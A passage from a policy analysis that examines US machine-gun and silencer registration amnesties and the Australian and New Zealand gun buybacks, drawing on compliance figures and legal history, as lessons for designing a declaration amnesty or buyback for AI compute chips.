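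Congress added a permanent version of the same protection to the firearms act, as section 5848, but did not extend it to false information. The registration form also warned owners of this exception. An owner who registered a gun and lied about its origin could therefore be prosecuted for the lie, with the form as evidence. A chip amnesty would need the same exception so that prosecutors could, for example, charge a company that declares 20 of its 40 smuggled chips and signs a statement that it has no others.

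Subsection (d) lets the Treasury hold any number of further amnesties, with public notice, for up to 90 days each. It provides "immunity from liability", which sounds broader than a bar on using evidence and closer to transactional immunity. This reading is untested because no Treasury secretary or later official has formally used the power.

The act also raised the maximum penalty for not registering to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A defense lawyer later told the Supreme Court that the old maximum was five years. Leonard and Zeckhauser describe the same twist in the schedule of penalties for tax amnesties.

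### What the Court made of the new law

The first big test of the new act was *United States v. Freed* (1971). Donald Freed and Shirley Jean Sutherland faced charges in California for possessing unregistered hand grenades. A district judge dismissed the case, ruling that the act still compelled self-incrimination, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it.

The Court relied on two changes. Under the new act, the person receiving a weapon can't register it. The seller or giver must apply first, naming the recipient and enclosing the recipient's fingerprints and photograph, and the transfer may go ahead only after the government approves. Someone who obtains a grenade illegally therefore has no form to fill in and no admission to make. The second change was the immunity, backed by an administrative practice of not sharing registration records with other federal or state agencies. The Court held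 that the two changes together fully protected people against incriminating themselves over past and present offences, and left no substantial risk over future ones.

*Freed* did not rule directly on the amnesty, because the defendants had received their grenades after the 1968 changes. In the hearing transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court's *The United States vs. Donald Freed and Shirley Jean Sutherland* (1971), one justice asked what the act did for somebody who had already possessed unregistered grenades for five years. The government's lawyer answered that such a person had to come in during the 30 days, and that the limits on use made this constitutional. That answer seems right given what the Court later held, but the Court didn't have to decide the point.

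The lawyer also said that, apart from the amnesty, someone who receives an unregistered firearm cannot cure the offence. ATF says the same today. The new law did not allow the old practice of stamping late forms as innocent mistakes, so Congress gave owners a generous one-month amnesty and then removed the safe harbor.

In *Freed*, the Court held that prosecutors need not prove that an owner knew the weapon was unregistered, which made the law even harder on people who had never heard of the registration rule. According to Bardwell, *Staples v. United States* (1994) later required prosecutors to prove that the owner knew the relevant features of the weapon, such as that a rifle fired automatically. Ignorance of the registration rule is still no defense. Under a similar chip law, a physics department that knows it has three servers but has never heard of covered clusters would also have no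 defense, although a court might not treat servers like the grenades in *Freed*.

### Thirty days in November

The amnesty ran from 2 November to 1 December 1968. It opened eleven days after the president signed the act, which left little time to publicize it. Dan Shea, who argued for a new amnesty in *Small Arms Review* in 2009, calls the first one poorly advertised and little known. Some collectors later believed that the government had used only 30 days of a 90-day amnesty and still owed them 60. Larson explains that they had confused the two subsections, since the 90-day limit applies only to later amnesties.

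The terms were very lenient. Owners paid nothing and, as in 1934, gave no fingerprints or photographs. They could register a gun even in a state that prohibited it. Forgotten Weapons' *What You Didn't Know About the 1968 Machine Gun Amnesty*, an article on a website for collectors, says the government accepted guns stolen from military property rooms and guns with defaced serial numbers, and that even felons could register a machine gun and keep the right to own it. The article cites no records, and its account goes beyond the text of section 207, which only stops prosecutors from using the registration and would not by itself excuse a theft. But without the registration or other evidence, the government would rarely be able to prosecute the theft, so the practical effect may have been much the same.

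Many collectors distrusted the amnesty. Some expected the government to use the forms to find and arrest them, and others thought registration was the first step towards confiscation. Neither happened, so in terms of the owner's choice between declaring and hiding, they overestimated *q*, the chance that the state breaks its promise. But they couldn't have known that in November 1968. The Supreme Court had only recently stopped the same government from prosecuting people over the same kind of form, and nobody had yet tested the new immunity in court.

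Owners who registered did better than they could have expected. In 1986 Congress banned civilians from acquiring machine guns, except those lawfully possessed before 19 May of that year. Guns registered in 1968 therefore became part of a fixed supply that private owners could legally trade, while identical unregistered guns were contraband. This reward for registering was accidental, and a similar one would not help much with chips because they wear out too fast.

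### Sixty-five thousand, out of what?

About 65,000 firearms entered the register during the amnesty, according to Larson. ATF gave the number as 57,223 in 1996, and it was 57,238 in data from July 1998.

Nearly 8,000 registrations had thus gone missing from the total. Part of the explanation is harmless. Congress allowed ATF to remove weapons from the act if they were mainly collector's items and unlikely to be used as weapons, and ATF removed some of the amnesty guns this way, though Larson doesn't say how many. The rise of 15 is odder, since nobody could have registered a gun under the 1968 amnesty in 1997. Larson suggests that ATF had restored some guns to the registry after owners produced valid paperwork that was missing from ATF's files.

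Neither total measures how complete the register was, because no one knows how many guns people should have registered. Shea reports that ATF thought at the time that ten machine guns had stayed unregistered for every one registered. If so, the register covered one in eleven machine guns, or about 9 percent. But Shea cites no document, and it isn't clear how ATF could have known. The share would be 17 percent if the ratio was five to one, and 5 percent if it was twenty to one. Multiplying 65,000 by ten also wouldn't give the number of missing machine guns, since the 65,000 included other weapons.

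The figure of 65,000 combines late declarations with on-time ones. The 1968 act had just extended the register to grenades, rockets and other "destructive devices", and the amnesty also covered deactivated war trophies. People who owned only these newly covered items had broken no registration rule before November 1968, so they were making an ordinary first declaration. The published totals don't separate the two groups, so the number of people who used the forgiveness is unknown.

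The government told the Supreme Court in January 1971 that the register held more than 180,000 firearms, most of them registered to law enforcement officials. If the amnesty brought in 65,000, about a third of the register came from that single month. Even so, nine in ten of the guns that belonged on the register could still have been unregistered.

A chip authority could avoid some of this by adding one box to the form to record whether each declaration was on time or late and whether the owner was newly covered. Estimating the stock would still be difficult, but chip manufacturers have sales records, whereas nobody kept a list of the machine guns American soldiers brought home.

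### What a bad register does to honest owners

In 1997, partly because of Larson's complaints, the chairman of a House committee asked the Treasury's inspector general to audit the register, the first audit by anyone outside ATF. By Larson's account, the inspector general concluded in each of two reports in late 1998 that the data might not be accurate or reliable. An estimated 100,000 or more weapons were still registered to people who had died.

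ATF wrote to Larson in May 1999 that it had given the auditors its figures on the understanding that they were "not accurate", because some of the database's reporting functions didn't work properly. Larson found no such warning in the audits, one of which described the figures as the best available.

A missing entry in the register can make a gun's owner a felon, because the offence is having a gun that isn't registered. The owner must then produce the original form, which is perhaps thirty years old, and may have lost it in a fire or never received it from a relative who died. Larson describes cases in which ATF had no record of a gun but added it to the register after heirs showed valid papers. In other cases, ATF apparently confiscated guns that had probably been registered, because the family had only circumstantial evidence. Larson was campaigning for a new amnesty and may have picked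 the worst examples, but the risk follows from how the law works.

This risk falls only on people who registered, since anyone who didn't has no entry to lose. If owners come to believe that the state may lose their declaration and then prosecute them, declaring becomes less attractive, and *q* rises even though no official has broken a promise.

For chips, errors in the register would also make the count unreliable. Suppose a register covers one million chips and loses 1 percent of its entries. Inspectors could then find up to 10,000 chips with no record, all properly declared, and would have to distinguish them from chips that somebody hid. A foreign government with the same data would have no particular reason to believe that the records had been lost. Giving owners a signed receipt that counts as proof of declaration, whatever the database shows, would protect them. The draft treaty's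 requirement to update the register every 90 days should also catch some of the errors, and would at least keep entries for dead owners from accumulating.

### Why there was no second amnesty

Larson thought a new amnesty would let owners repair defective records and would strengthen ATF's prosecutions, because defendants could no longer blame errors in the register. In 1999, ATF sent Congress a list of ten disadvantages of an amnesty. Congressional staff were interested in the errors but left the amnesty to other committees, and no amnesty followed.

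Larson reports that ATF still accepted registrations for a number of years after 1968, in a way that the inspector general thought may have been illegal because ATF never published the required notice. From March 1994, ATF also allowed owners to register certain shotguns that it had reclassified as destructive devices. This was reasonable, since the shotguns had been legal when those owners bought them. ATF thus repeatedly accepted late registrations under a system that in theory allowed none, which suggests that a chip law with no route for late declaration would soon acquire an unofficial one.

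Shea's main difficulty in arguing for a proper second amnesty was that people have made machine guns illegally since 1968, sometimes with little more than a hacksaw and a length of tube. An amnesty without conditions would legalize these guns too. It might also tempt people to make more while it lasted, since registration would turn an illegal gun into a valuable legal one. Shea therefore proposed to admit only guns that could have been registered by the end of November 1968. This is sensible, but it requires establishing each gun's age, which is easy enough for a captured German MP40 and much harder for a homemade Sten gun.

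Chips should be easier to date than machine guns, because their serial numbers can usually be traced to a production batch. A late-declaration period could therefore cover only chips that existed, or that the owner had bought, before the original deadline. Anyone who bought smuggled chips during the amnesty would have to forge an invoice to pass them off as older chips they had forgotten to declare.

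### The pistol-brace registration of 2023

The same register had another free registration period in 2023. A stabilizing brace straps a large pistol to the shooter's forearm, but many people rest it against the shoulder instead, which makes the pistol work rather like a short rifle. In January of that year, the Justice Department issued a rule that classified most pistols with braces as short-barreled rifles, according to ATF's *Information Regarding Pending NFA Forbearance Applicants*. Owners had 120 days, until the end of May, to register them without paying the $200 tax. They could also remove the brace, fit a longer barrel, or get rid of the gun.

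ATF received about 255,000 applications by the deadline. It estimated that there were about 3 million braced pistols, while the Congressional Research Service had cited unofficial estimates of 10 million to 40 million. Applications therefore equaled about 8.5 percent of the stock on ATF's estimate, 2.5 percent on the lower unofficial estimate and 0.6 percent on the higher one. These figures understate compliance because an unknown number of owners obeyed the rule by removing the brace without telling anyone.

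The period was four times as long as the one in 1968, and it was much better publicized, partly because gun owners were furious about the rule. Yet on any of these estimates, the great majority of the guns were never registered. This weakens the idea that more time produces a fuller count. More time may still help owners who are unaware of a rule or who procrastinate, but many of these owners knew about the rule and didn't accept it. They had bought the braces legally, ATF had allowed many of them for years, and several groups were already challenging the rule in court.

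About a week before the deadline, an appeals court stopped the government from enforcing the rule against the plaintiffs in one of the cases. In June 2024, a federal judge in Texas struck it down altogether. Pew Pew Tactical, a commercial gun website, reports that ATF has since moved to repeal it formally.

More than two years after the deadline, some owners who had applied on time to register their pistols were still waiting for an answer. ATF gave them until 10 November 2025 to withdraw their forms. Otherwise, it would process the forms and register the pistols as short-barreled rifles, under a rule that no longer existed. These owners had given the government their details unnecessarily, while those who had not applied did not need to do anything.

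### The October 2026 retreat

The government has now stopped enforcing much of the registration requirement. In July 2025 Congress cut the $200 tax on silencers, short-barreled guns and "any other weapons" to zero. Since the 1934 act rests on the power to tax, this left the registration rules for those weapons without an obvious legal basis. On 5 August 2026 Judge James Hendrix, in Texas, struck down those rules, but only for the plaintiffs. The Justice Department had a week to ask for a delay but did not, according to Lickenbrock (2026), in *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown.

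On 9 October the department announced that it would not appeal and would stop enforcing the rules against anyone. ATF's director, Rob Cekada, called a nationwide policy the "best and fairest thing to do" because it avoided a patchwork (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). ATF (2026) said the tax and registration rules still apply in full to machine guns and destructive devices.

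This promise is much weaker than the one in section 207. Congress wrote the 1968 immunity into law, and the owner received a registration. In 2026 the owner of an unregistered silencer has only the department's word that it won't prosecute, and ATF has warned that enforcement could resume if Congress brings back a tax, a higher court overturns the ruling, or the department changes its position. According to *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), ATF also says that unregistered weapons would then be contraband and that the law generally provides no way to register them afterwards. State laws still apply in the meantime.

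The register holds about 6.9 million silencers. One large retailer plans to supply 30,000 dealers with silencers that customers can buy over the counter, so the number of unregistered silencers could grow quickly. If a later government wanted all silencers registered, it would probably have to use the 1968 amnesty power.

In these episodes, whether owners benefited from waiting to register depended on whether the rule survived, which an owner has to guess at the start. The families of machine-gun owners who didn't register in 1968 have been exposed to a felony charge for 58 years. Owners of braced pistols did well by waiting, as have people with unregistered silencers so far.

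That guess affects how much a buyback must pay. For the owner of 16 H100s in the earlier example, hiding is worth $200,000 when the chance of detection is 20 percent. If the owner also sees a 30 percent chance that a court or a new government will abolish the register before any inspector arrives, the chance of punishment falls to 14 percent and hiding is worth $290,000. A buyback would then have to pay $90,000 more to match it, and lawsuits filed in the first week of an amnesty could raise the owner's estimate well above 30 percent.

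Most braced-pistol owners were responding to an agency's reinterpretation of an old law, which a single judge could undo. A chip register based on a new statute and an international agreement should be harder to overturn, so owners might take it more seriously. But the government stopped enforcing the rules on silencers even though they had been based on a statute for 92 years.

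## Australia's gun buybacks from 1996

In 1996 Australia banned several common types of rifle and shotgun, gave owners a year to hand them in without penalty, and paid them about what the guns had been worth. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns. The American owners who registered machine guns in 1968, by contrast, kept them and received no money. A chip register would also mostly leave chips with their owners, so the Australian scheme most closely resembles a chip buyback. But eight state and territory governments ran the scheme in slightly different ways, which gives some evidence on how an amnesty's length and payments affect the number of guns handed in.

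### A ban with a year to comply

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with a semi-automatic rifle killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Twelve days later, ministers from every Australian government agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and both semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), they had discussed most of the planned measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without reaching agreement. Farmers and a few others could keep some of the banned types for work. The plan also required every state to license owners and register all guns, which some states had never done.

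In most states, the amnesty and the payments both ran from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997. The states collected the guns, and the federal government reimbursed the states from a one-year increase in the levy that helps fund public health insurance. Owners received about A$304 million, or A$475 a gun. Running the scheme cost the states another A$57 million, and the national advertising campaign cost A$4 million. Gun dealers received payment for their stock and could also claim for lost business.

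*Australia* (2003), a book chapter on the buyback by Reuter and Mouzos, cites a survey in which over 95 percent of people knew of the new gun laws and 56 percent strongly favored them. Lack of publicity can therefore explain few of the missed deadlines, though some owners may not have realized that the laws covered their own gun. A chip register would probably begin with much less publicity.

### One price list for eight governments

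The ministers agreed to value each gun at its price in March 1996, and to use the same values everywhere so that owners couldn't take their guns to whichever state paid most. Moving guns between states would have been easy, because there are no routine checks for them at Australian state borders. The states also had little reason to keep prices down, because the federal government was reimbursing them.

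A working group that included an importer and the government's valuation office drew up the price list. It used advertisements from every gun magazine then on sale in Australia, importers' recommended retail prices, and advice from leading retailers. The first version had values for about 340 new and used guns. The prices were from March 1996, before the massacre, so neither the ban nor the promise of a buyback could affect them.

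The price list came out on 5 August 1996. By then police in the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra, had accepted about 1,000 newly banned guns, which they had to store until they knew how much to pay for them.

Owners also had many models that weren't on the list. State officials told the auditors that they and others had suggested adding about 200. There was no clear procedure for doing so, so some states set their own prices and may have paid different amounts for the same gun. The NSW Government's *Firearms (Compensation) Regulation 1996* (1996) had a separate procedure for unlisted guns. It also let dealers offer banned guns for sale overseas, but to get compensation for unsold guns, they had to surrender them before the scheme closed. A chip treaty would need stricter export rules, because someone still has to count a chip after it is sold abroad.

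Most owners seem to have thought the prices fair. The Sporting Shooters' Association surveyed its members, and about two-thirds of those who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they had received. The survey is only a rough guide, because about 8,000 of the association's 70,000 members replied and the auditors saw some 2,150 of the replies. However, members of a shooters' association had little reason to overstate their satisfaction with the scheme.

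The full March price was generous to a law-abiding owner, who could no longer use the gun or legally sell it to another private buyer once the ban took effect. An owner willing to sell it illegally might have got much more. New South Wales police later collected black-market prices for five kinds of gun, and Reuter and Mouzos report that four of them sold for at least four times the legal retail price. These weren't necessarily banned models, and the prices date from after the buyback. If the banned rifles were similar, an owner offered $500 in the buyback could have sold the rifle illegally for about $2,000.

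### How complete was the count?

Since some states had no register, nobody knew how many banned guns there were. The states combined their own estimates, some of them little better than guesses, and arrived at about 1.5 million. On that figure, completeness was 43 percent:

$$\frac{640{,}000}{1{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.43$$

Reuter and Mouzos estimate that owners handed in 40 to 80 percent of the banned guns, depending on the assumed size of the original stock. The low end implies a stock of 1.6 million guns and the high end 800,000. Owners therefore kept between 160,000 and 960,000 of them, a sixfold range.

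The share of guns handed in probably varied by state. Tasmanian police estimated that owners there had handed in 90 percent. For New South Wales and Queensland, where the shooters' lobby was stronger, the figure may have been only 50 percent, though this comes from Gun Control Australia, a campaign group. The table uses state totals that Reuter and Mouzos published. The last two columns show the number of guns divided by the population and the payments divided by the number of guns.

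| State or territory | Guns collected | Guns per 100,000 people | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 207,409 | 4,300 | $491 |
| New South Wales | 155,774 | 2,400 | $536 |
| Queensland | 130,893 | 3,600 | $517 |
| South Australia | 64,811 | 4,300 | $391 |
| Western Australia | 51,499 | 2,700 | $364 |
| Tasmania | 34,584 | 6,900 | $568 |
| Northern Territory | 9,474 | 4,700 | $532 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 5,246 | 1,700 | $534 |

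The state estimates don't fit well with a national stock of 1.5 million. If Tasmania collected 90 percent of its banned guns, Victoria 70 percent, and New South Wales and Queensland 50 percent each, those four states started with about 910,000. If the other four states and territories collected between 50 and 80 percent, the national stock was about 1.1 million and the buyback collected around 60 percent of it. These calculations rest on other people's guesses, and the Victorian figure covers only registered guns, so the true share was probably lower.

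Victoria had a register, so its figures are better. In 1996 it had 220,000 registered guns of the newly banned types. Owners handed in about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of these had never been on the register. That leaves 168,000 registered ones:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 210{,}000}{220{,}000} \approx 0.76$$

Reuter and Mouzos put this success rate at about 70 percent, which doesn't follow from their numbers. Even the exact total in the table gives 75 percent, so rounding can't explain the difference. The rate would be 70 percent only if about 27 percent of the surrendered guns had been unregistered.

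The true rate for registered guns may have been higher than 76 percent. Some of the 220,000 were of types that farmers could lawfully keep for work, so they shouldn't count as missing. If there were 20,000 of these, the rate would be 84 percent.

But the 42,000 unregistered guns that came in show that the register was incomplete. If Victoria had 100,000 unregistered banned guns, owners handed in 66 percent of all banned guns there, and if it had 200,000, they handed in 50 percent. A chip authority that measured its success only against sellers' records would likewise learn a lot about chips sold openly but almost nothing about smuggled ones.

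### What owners said in surveys

The federal government also commissioned telephone surveys, which estimated the share of owners who had complied instead of the share of guns handed in. The first, in mid-1996, found that at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun. The government considered the number unreliable because many people didn't yet know which guns the law covered. A survey in mid-1997 found that about 650,000 people had originally owned a banned gun and about 170,000 still did. On those figures, 74 percent of owners had complied about three months before the buyback ended. Of the rest, 84 percent said they would probably hand theirs in.

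Some of these people were probably not telling the truth. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the survey implied that about 500,000 adults had disposed of a gun because of the new laws, but official records showed that only about 450,000 banned guns were handed in. More than half of gun-owning households had two or more guns, so one would expect more guns than people. Some respondents may have handed in guns that weren't banned, or sold them. But interviewers were asking people by telephone whether they still had an illegal weapon, at a time of strong public disapproval. Reuter and Mouzos warn that answers to such questions are particularly suspect.

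### The capital's register

The best completeness figure comes from the Australian Capital Territory, the smallest jurisdiction, which had about 3,800 banned guns on its register. When the scheme closed, police could list the 144 guns still outstanding and their 137 owners. Completeness for registered guns was therefore 96 percent.

An owner on that list could expect a visit from the police. In the terms of the earlier model, the chance of detection was close to one, so it made little sense to keep a $500 rifle when the state would pay full price for it. The Victorian register should have had the same effect, and it is unclear why the rate there was so much lower. Possible reasons are that Victoria had almost sixty times as many guns to check and that its figure includes guns farmers were allowed to keep.

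The territory collected 5,380 banned guns, by the audit's count. At least 1,700 of them, nearly a third, can't have been among the 3,800 on the register. Some may have come from owners in New South Wales, which surrounds the territory. The others were illegal guns that the police hadn't known about, and their owners received the same payment as everyone else. Nobody knows how many more such guns stayed hidden.

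An older scheme in the same territory gives a rough comparison. It had been running since the territory banned some military-style rifles under a 1991 law, and it paid a dealer's valuation for any type of gun. By May 1996 it had collected 829 guns. The national scheme collected more than six times as many in about sixteen months, partly because it banned far more types of gun and partly because Port Arthur had changed many people's minds about owning one. But the older scheme's offer to pay for guns, without a general ban, had evidently left most of them with their owners.

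### Did a longer period help?

The Australian Capital Territory planned to close its scheme on 17 May 1997, but a week beforehand it extended the deadline to 30 September. When it announced the extension, owners had surrendered about 3,350 of the 3,800 registered guns, or 88 percent. By September the figure was 96 percent, so owners had surrendered two-thirds of the remaining 450 guns after the extension.

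Some of those 300 guns would have arrived in the week before the old deadline if the government had kept it. The auditors also give about 3,350 as the total number of surrenders they checked, so that figure may include some unregistered guns. If it does, fewer registered guns had come in by May, and the extension brought in more of them than it seems. Either way, the extra months probably helped somewhat, and they did little harm because the police already knew where the missing guns were.

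Owners nationwide had surrendered about 450,000 guns by the mid-1997 survey, and they surrendered about 190,000 more before the buyback closed. The pace rose from roughly 50,000 a month in the first nine months to 63,000 a month in the last three. Surrenders usually slow down as the willing owners run out, so the faster pace at the end suggests that many people were waiting for the deadline. An earlier deadline would have brought these late surrenders forward, so a nine-month scheme would not necessarily have lost the last 190,000 guns.

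South Australia offers the best chance to study the length of the amnesty separately from the length of the payment period. It announced that it would stop paying on 31 December 1996 but would keep the amnesty open until 30 September 1997, like the other states. An owner who came forward in March 1997 would have escaped prosecution but received no payment. The design is sensible because it rewards early surrender and still lets latecomers comply.

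The federal government then asked South Australia to pay for another two months to buy back unregistered guns. If the state started in October, as most others did, it paid for about five months. It collected 4,300 guns per 100,000 people. Victoria, which started in mid-August, paid for more than thirteen months and collected the same number per head, so the shorter payment period did not obviously reduce the number of guns collected.

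This comparison is weak for three reasons. Nobody knows how many banned guns South Australia had, so 4,300 could have been a large or small share of them. The audit gives no monthly counts, so it doesn't show whether surrenders collapsed when the payments stopped. And a common price list stops owners from shopping for a better price but not for a later deadline, so South Australians who missed the payments could have taken their guns to Victoria, where the same list still applied.

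The average payment doesn't settle the matter either. South Australia paid $391 a gun, compared with about $492 nationally. If its guns were worth as much as those elsewhere, its spending would have covered about 52,000 of them, and owners would have surrendered the other 13,000 without payment. But Western Australia's average was even lower, and that state paid until the end. Owners in both states may have had cheaper guns.

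### Surrender without payment

Every state used the same price list, so the buyback can't show whether higher prices would have brought in more guns. The average payment per gun differed between states mainly because the mix of guns differed. The only available comparison is between paying for guns and not paying for them.

During the 1996–97 amnesty, people could also hand in unregistered guns of types that remained legal, but they received no money for them. In New South Wales, they handed in 37,000 of these, compared with 155,000 banned guns that the state paid for. The difference doesn't measure the effect of payment, because owners of legal types could instead get a license, register the gun and keep it, an option most owners of banned guns didn't have.

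In 2001 New South Wales held another amnesty, which lasted four months and offered no payment. Owners surrendered 5,772 guns and registered 72,000, more than twelve times as many. Reuter and Mouzos got these figures privately from Helen Begg of the state police, and nobody seems to have published a fuller account.

The 72,000 registrations are probably the most useful Australian number for a chip register, because they came from owners who declared their guns late and kept them. Penalties alone are unlikely to have persuaded these owners to register. In one year around that time, New South Wales courts convicted 284 people whose main offence was possessing a gun without a license. Only eleven went to prison, and most were fined, with an average fine of $439. The state's first police unit for illegal firearms, set up in 1999, arrested only 28 people on gun charges in its first eighteen months.

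Four years after the deadline for the first registration, at least 77,000 guns in the state were still unregistered, even though nearly everyone had known about the new laws. Many owners had presumably handed in a banned rifle for payment but not bothered to register an old shotgun.

However, the contrast between 72,000 guns declared and 5,772 surrendered doesn't prove that people prefer declaring to surrendering, at least not by a factor of twelve. Owners had already surrendered most of the banned guns in the buyback. They could register most of those that remained, so without payment they had little reason to give them up. Nobody estimated how many unregistered guns there were in 2001, so the share that owners declared is also unknown.

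New South Wales has since made its amnesty permanent. A licensed owner can take an unregistered gun to a dealer and register it, and anyone can surrender a gun for free. According to NSW Police's *Firearms Registry Performance and Data Report January 2024* (2024), people handed 8,738 guns to dealers and 3,603 to police between July 2021 and January 2024. The police count includes 771 guns that dealers had passed on, so the total was probably about 11,600, or some 370 a month. The 2001 amnesty brought in about 1,440 surrenders a month.

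A closing date may explain part of that difference, since an owner who can surrender a gun at any time has no reason to do it soon. But the permanent amnesty came twenty years later, after a series of temporary ones, when there were probably fewer guns left to collect. A permanent amnesty can also make up for its slower pace by lasting longer. At 370 surrenders a month, it would match the 2001 total in sixteen months.

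### Machine guns, cannon and five tonnes of parts

The planners had expected owners to bring in newly banned guns they had held legally, but some brought in weapons that were already illegal, such as submachine guns, mortars, flamethrowers, and rocket and grenade launchers. The Australian Capital Territory had pointed out in June 1996 that the guidelines ought to cover illegally held guns, but nobody changed them.

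When several states asked about payment after the scheme had started, the federal office in charge told them in late 1996 and early 1997 that it would reimburse them for all prohibited firearms. It hadn't checked the law, which covered only the newly banned types, or consulted its minister. Senior officials learned of the problem after newspapers reported that the Northern Territory had bought Second World War aircraft cannon. The Australian National Audit Office gives the number as 22 in one place and 23 in another, at a total cost of $440,000 to $460,000, or about $20,000 each. Queensland had paid about $2,500 for the same kind of cannon, which wasn't on the common list.

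Dealers also handed in far more spare parts than planned. One in Tasmania claimed and received about $2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Officials then decided to pay the normal price only for "commercial quantities" of parts and scrap value for the rest. A chip buyback could easily attract pallets of dead circuit boards similarly, so its price list would need to cover broken chips from the first day.

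The states spent at least $7.5 million on weapons and parts that the law didn't cover. Parliament approved these payments retrospectively on 2 October 1997, two days after the scheme had closed in most states. They made up only about 2.5 percent of what owners received, and removing a submachine gun from circulation is more valuable than removing a farmer's shotgun. The Victorian justice department paid $882,000 for 247 already illegal weapons, or about $3,600 each, seven times the state's average for all guns. It defended these payments as being in the public interest.

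South Australia and Western Australia accepted weapons that had already been illegal under the amnesty but refused to pay for them. Some owners there gave up such weapons without payment. The auditors thought the federal government should at least have considered applying the same policy nationwide.

Australia's buyback could have been a good test of whether payment draws out illegally held goods, because six governments paid for illegally held guns and two didn't, at the same time and under much the same law. But the federal government never required the states to count surrenders by category, so nobody can tell whether owners in Adelaide gave up fewer machine guns than owners in Melbourne. Governments would also have to choose whether to pay for smuggled chips, and recording the type and origin of every surrendered chip would cost almost nothing.

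### A total without a target

Every day, the government published the number of guns surrendered and the amount paid, but it never said how many guns it hoped to collect. The auditors sharply criticized the lack of a target, writing that it made it hard to assess whether the program had worked and that nobody could hold the government to account for the result.

The department replied that it couldn't have set a target, because police data were poor and its surveys couldn't make up for that. It also called the scheme an outstanding success that had removed almost 650,000 guns. The auditors thought a properly designed survey would have given a usable estimate. They seem right that a better survey was possible, but the mid-1997 results suggest that even a good one would have had trouble counting people who didn't want to admit to owning an illegal gun.

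A chip authority would need to settle its estimate of the chip stock before the amnesty opened. Otherwise, officials would be tempted to choose whichever estimate made the final count look good.

### The buyback that opened in November 2026

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them, Sajid Akram, legally owned six guns. Ten days later New South Wales passed a law that will limit most recreational hunters to four guns and most farmers and sport shooters to ten, or more if police approve them for certain groups. It also reclassifies some types of gun and restricts most licenses to citizens.

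New South Wales began buying back surplus guns on 2 November 2026 and plans to continue for 12 months. Because every affected gun is already registered, the state has a better estimate of the stock than the planners of 1996 had. In *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*, a joint announcement by the federal and state governments, Albanese, Minns and colleagues estimate that up to 274,000 guns are affected. These make up about 24 percent of all registered guns in the state and belong to about 50,000 people.

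The new price list in the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* has only seven prices: $450 for an air rifle, $600 for a small-caliber rimfire rifle, $650 or $850 for a shotgun, $850 for a semi-automatic handgun, and $1,000 for a revolver or a more powerful centrefire rifle. From early 2027, owners of guns worth $3,000 or more will be able to pay for a valuation and receive up to $10,000.

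Seven prices are much easier to administer than 340, and they leave owners less to dispute with police. But owners choose which guns to give up. Someone with six centrefire rifles and a limit of four will hand in the two worst, and may get $1,000 for a rifle worth $300. Someone whose surplus rifle is worth $2,900, just below the valuation threshold, also gets $1,000 and would do better to sell it to another licensed owner. New Zealand's 2019 buyback graded its payments by the gun's condition. With a flat price per chip, owners would surrender their most worn-out hardware first.

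The scheme also reverses the accidental policy of 1996–97 on illegal guns. The Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme* limits payment to lawfully held guns and sends people with illegal ones to the permanent amnesty, without payment. This avoids rewarding lawbreakers, but the money goes only to people whose guns the police could already find, and owners the state can't identify aren't paid to come forward.

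In 1996 every government joined within two weeks. Most states and territories had not signed up to the new buyback by a deadline in March 2026, according to *Albanese Government Gun Buyback Failure*, a press release from Duniam, an opposition politician. New South Wales joined in August, and the Australian Capital Territory followed later that month. New South Wales splits the cost equally with the federal government, but the territory had held out for the federal government to pay 75 percent, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). The conservative governments of Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory declined to join, as The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports.

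Western Australia had already run six buybacks of its own. The WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered* reports that 83,764 guns were surrendered between February 2024 and January 2026, compared with 51,499 in the state in 1996–97. The state government said at the time that it was also keen to take part in a national scheme.

The two members have only 29 percent of the country's registered guns, according to state figures in the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026). A common price list matters less when most states aren't buying, but owners could presumably sell their guns in those states instead. If an owner in northern New South Wales with two rifles over the limit sold them to a licensed buyer in Queensland, the count would fall in New South Wales but not nationally. Chip owners in a treaty's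 member countries could likewise sell to buyers in non-member countries.

The first count came out on 1 December. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners in New South Wales had surrendered 1,949 guns and had applied to hand in 8,946 more. The surrendered guns are 0.7 percent of the 274,000, or 4 percent with the applications included. To collect all 274,000 in a year, the state would need to take in nearly 23,000 a month.

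It is too early to call this a failure. Only six police stations accepted guns in November, and 34 more were due to start on 1 December. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reports that owners in several country towns, including Armidale and Tamworth, can't hand anything in until January. Owners of expensive guns also have good reason to wait for the valuations.

A more serious problem is that nobody has to surrender anything yet. When the buyback opened, the new limits were not in force, the government hadn't announced a date for them, and the police hadn't settled who could apply to keep extra guns. Field & Game Australia (2026), a shooters' group, correctly told its members in September not to assume that being over a future limit meant they had to give up guns immediately.

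The coming state election gives owners another reason to delay handing in their guns. In September the state opposition proposed halting the buyback and reviewing the restrictions, according to The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026). New South Wales votes in March 2027, and the buyback is due to stay open until that November. An owner who expects the law to survive can wait for the result and still collect the full $1,000 in April, with no risk of a penalty unless the limits take effect before then. If the opposition wins and drops the limits, the owner can keep the gun.

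## New Zealand's gun buyback of 2019

New Zealand paid owners of newly banned guns according to each gun's condition, so owners could not collect full price for worn-out rifles. It also counted the guns handed in more carefully than Australia had in 1996. But nobody knew how many banned guns there had been before the buyback, and official estimates ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000. Police collected or modified about 61,000, which could be nearly all of them or only a quarter.

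### Nine months from ban to deadline

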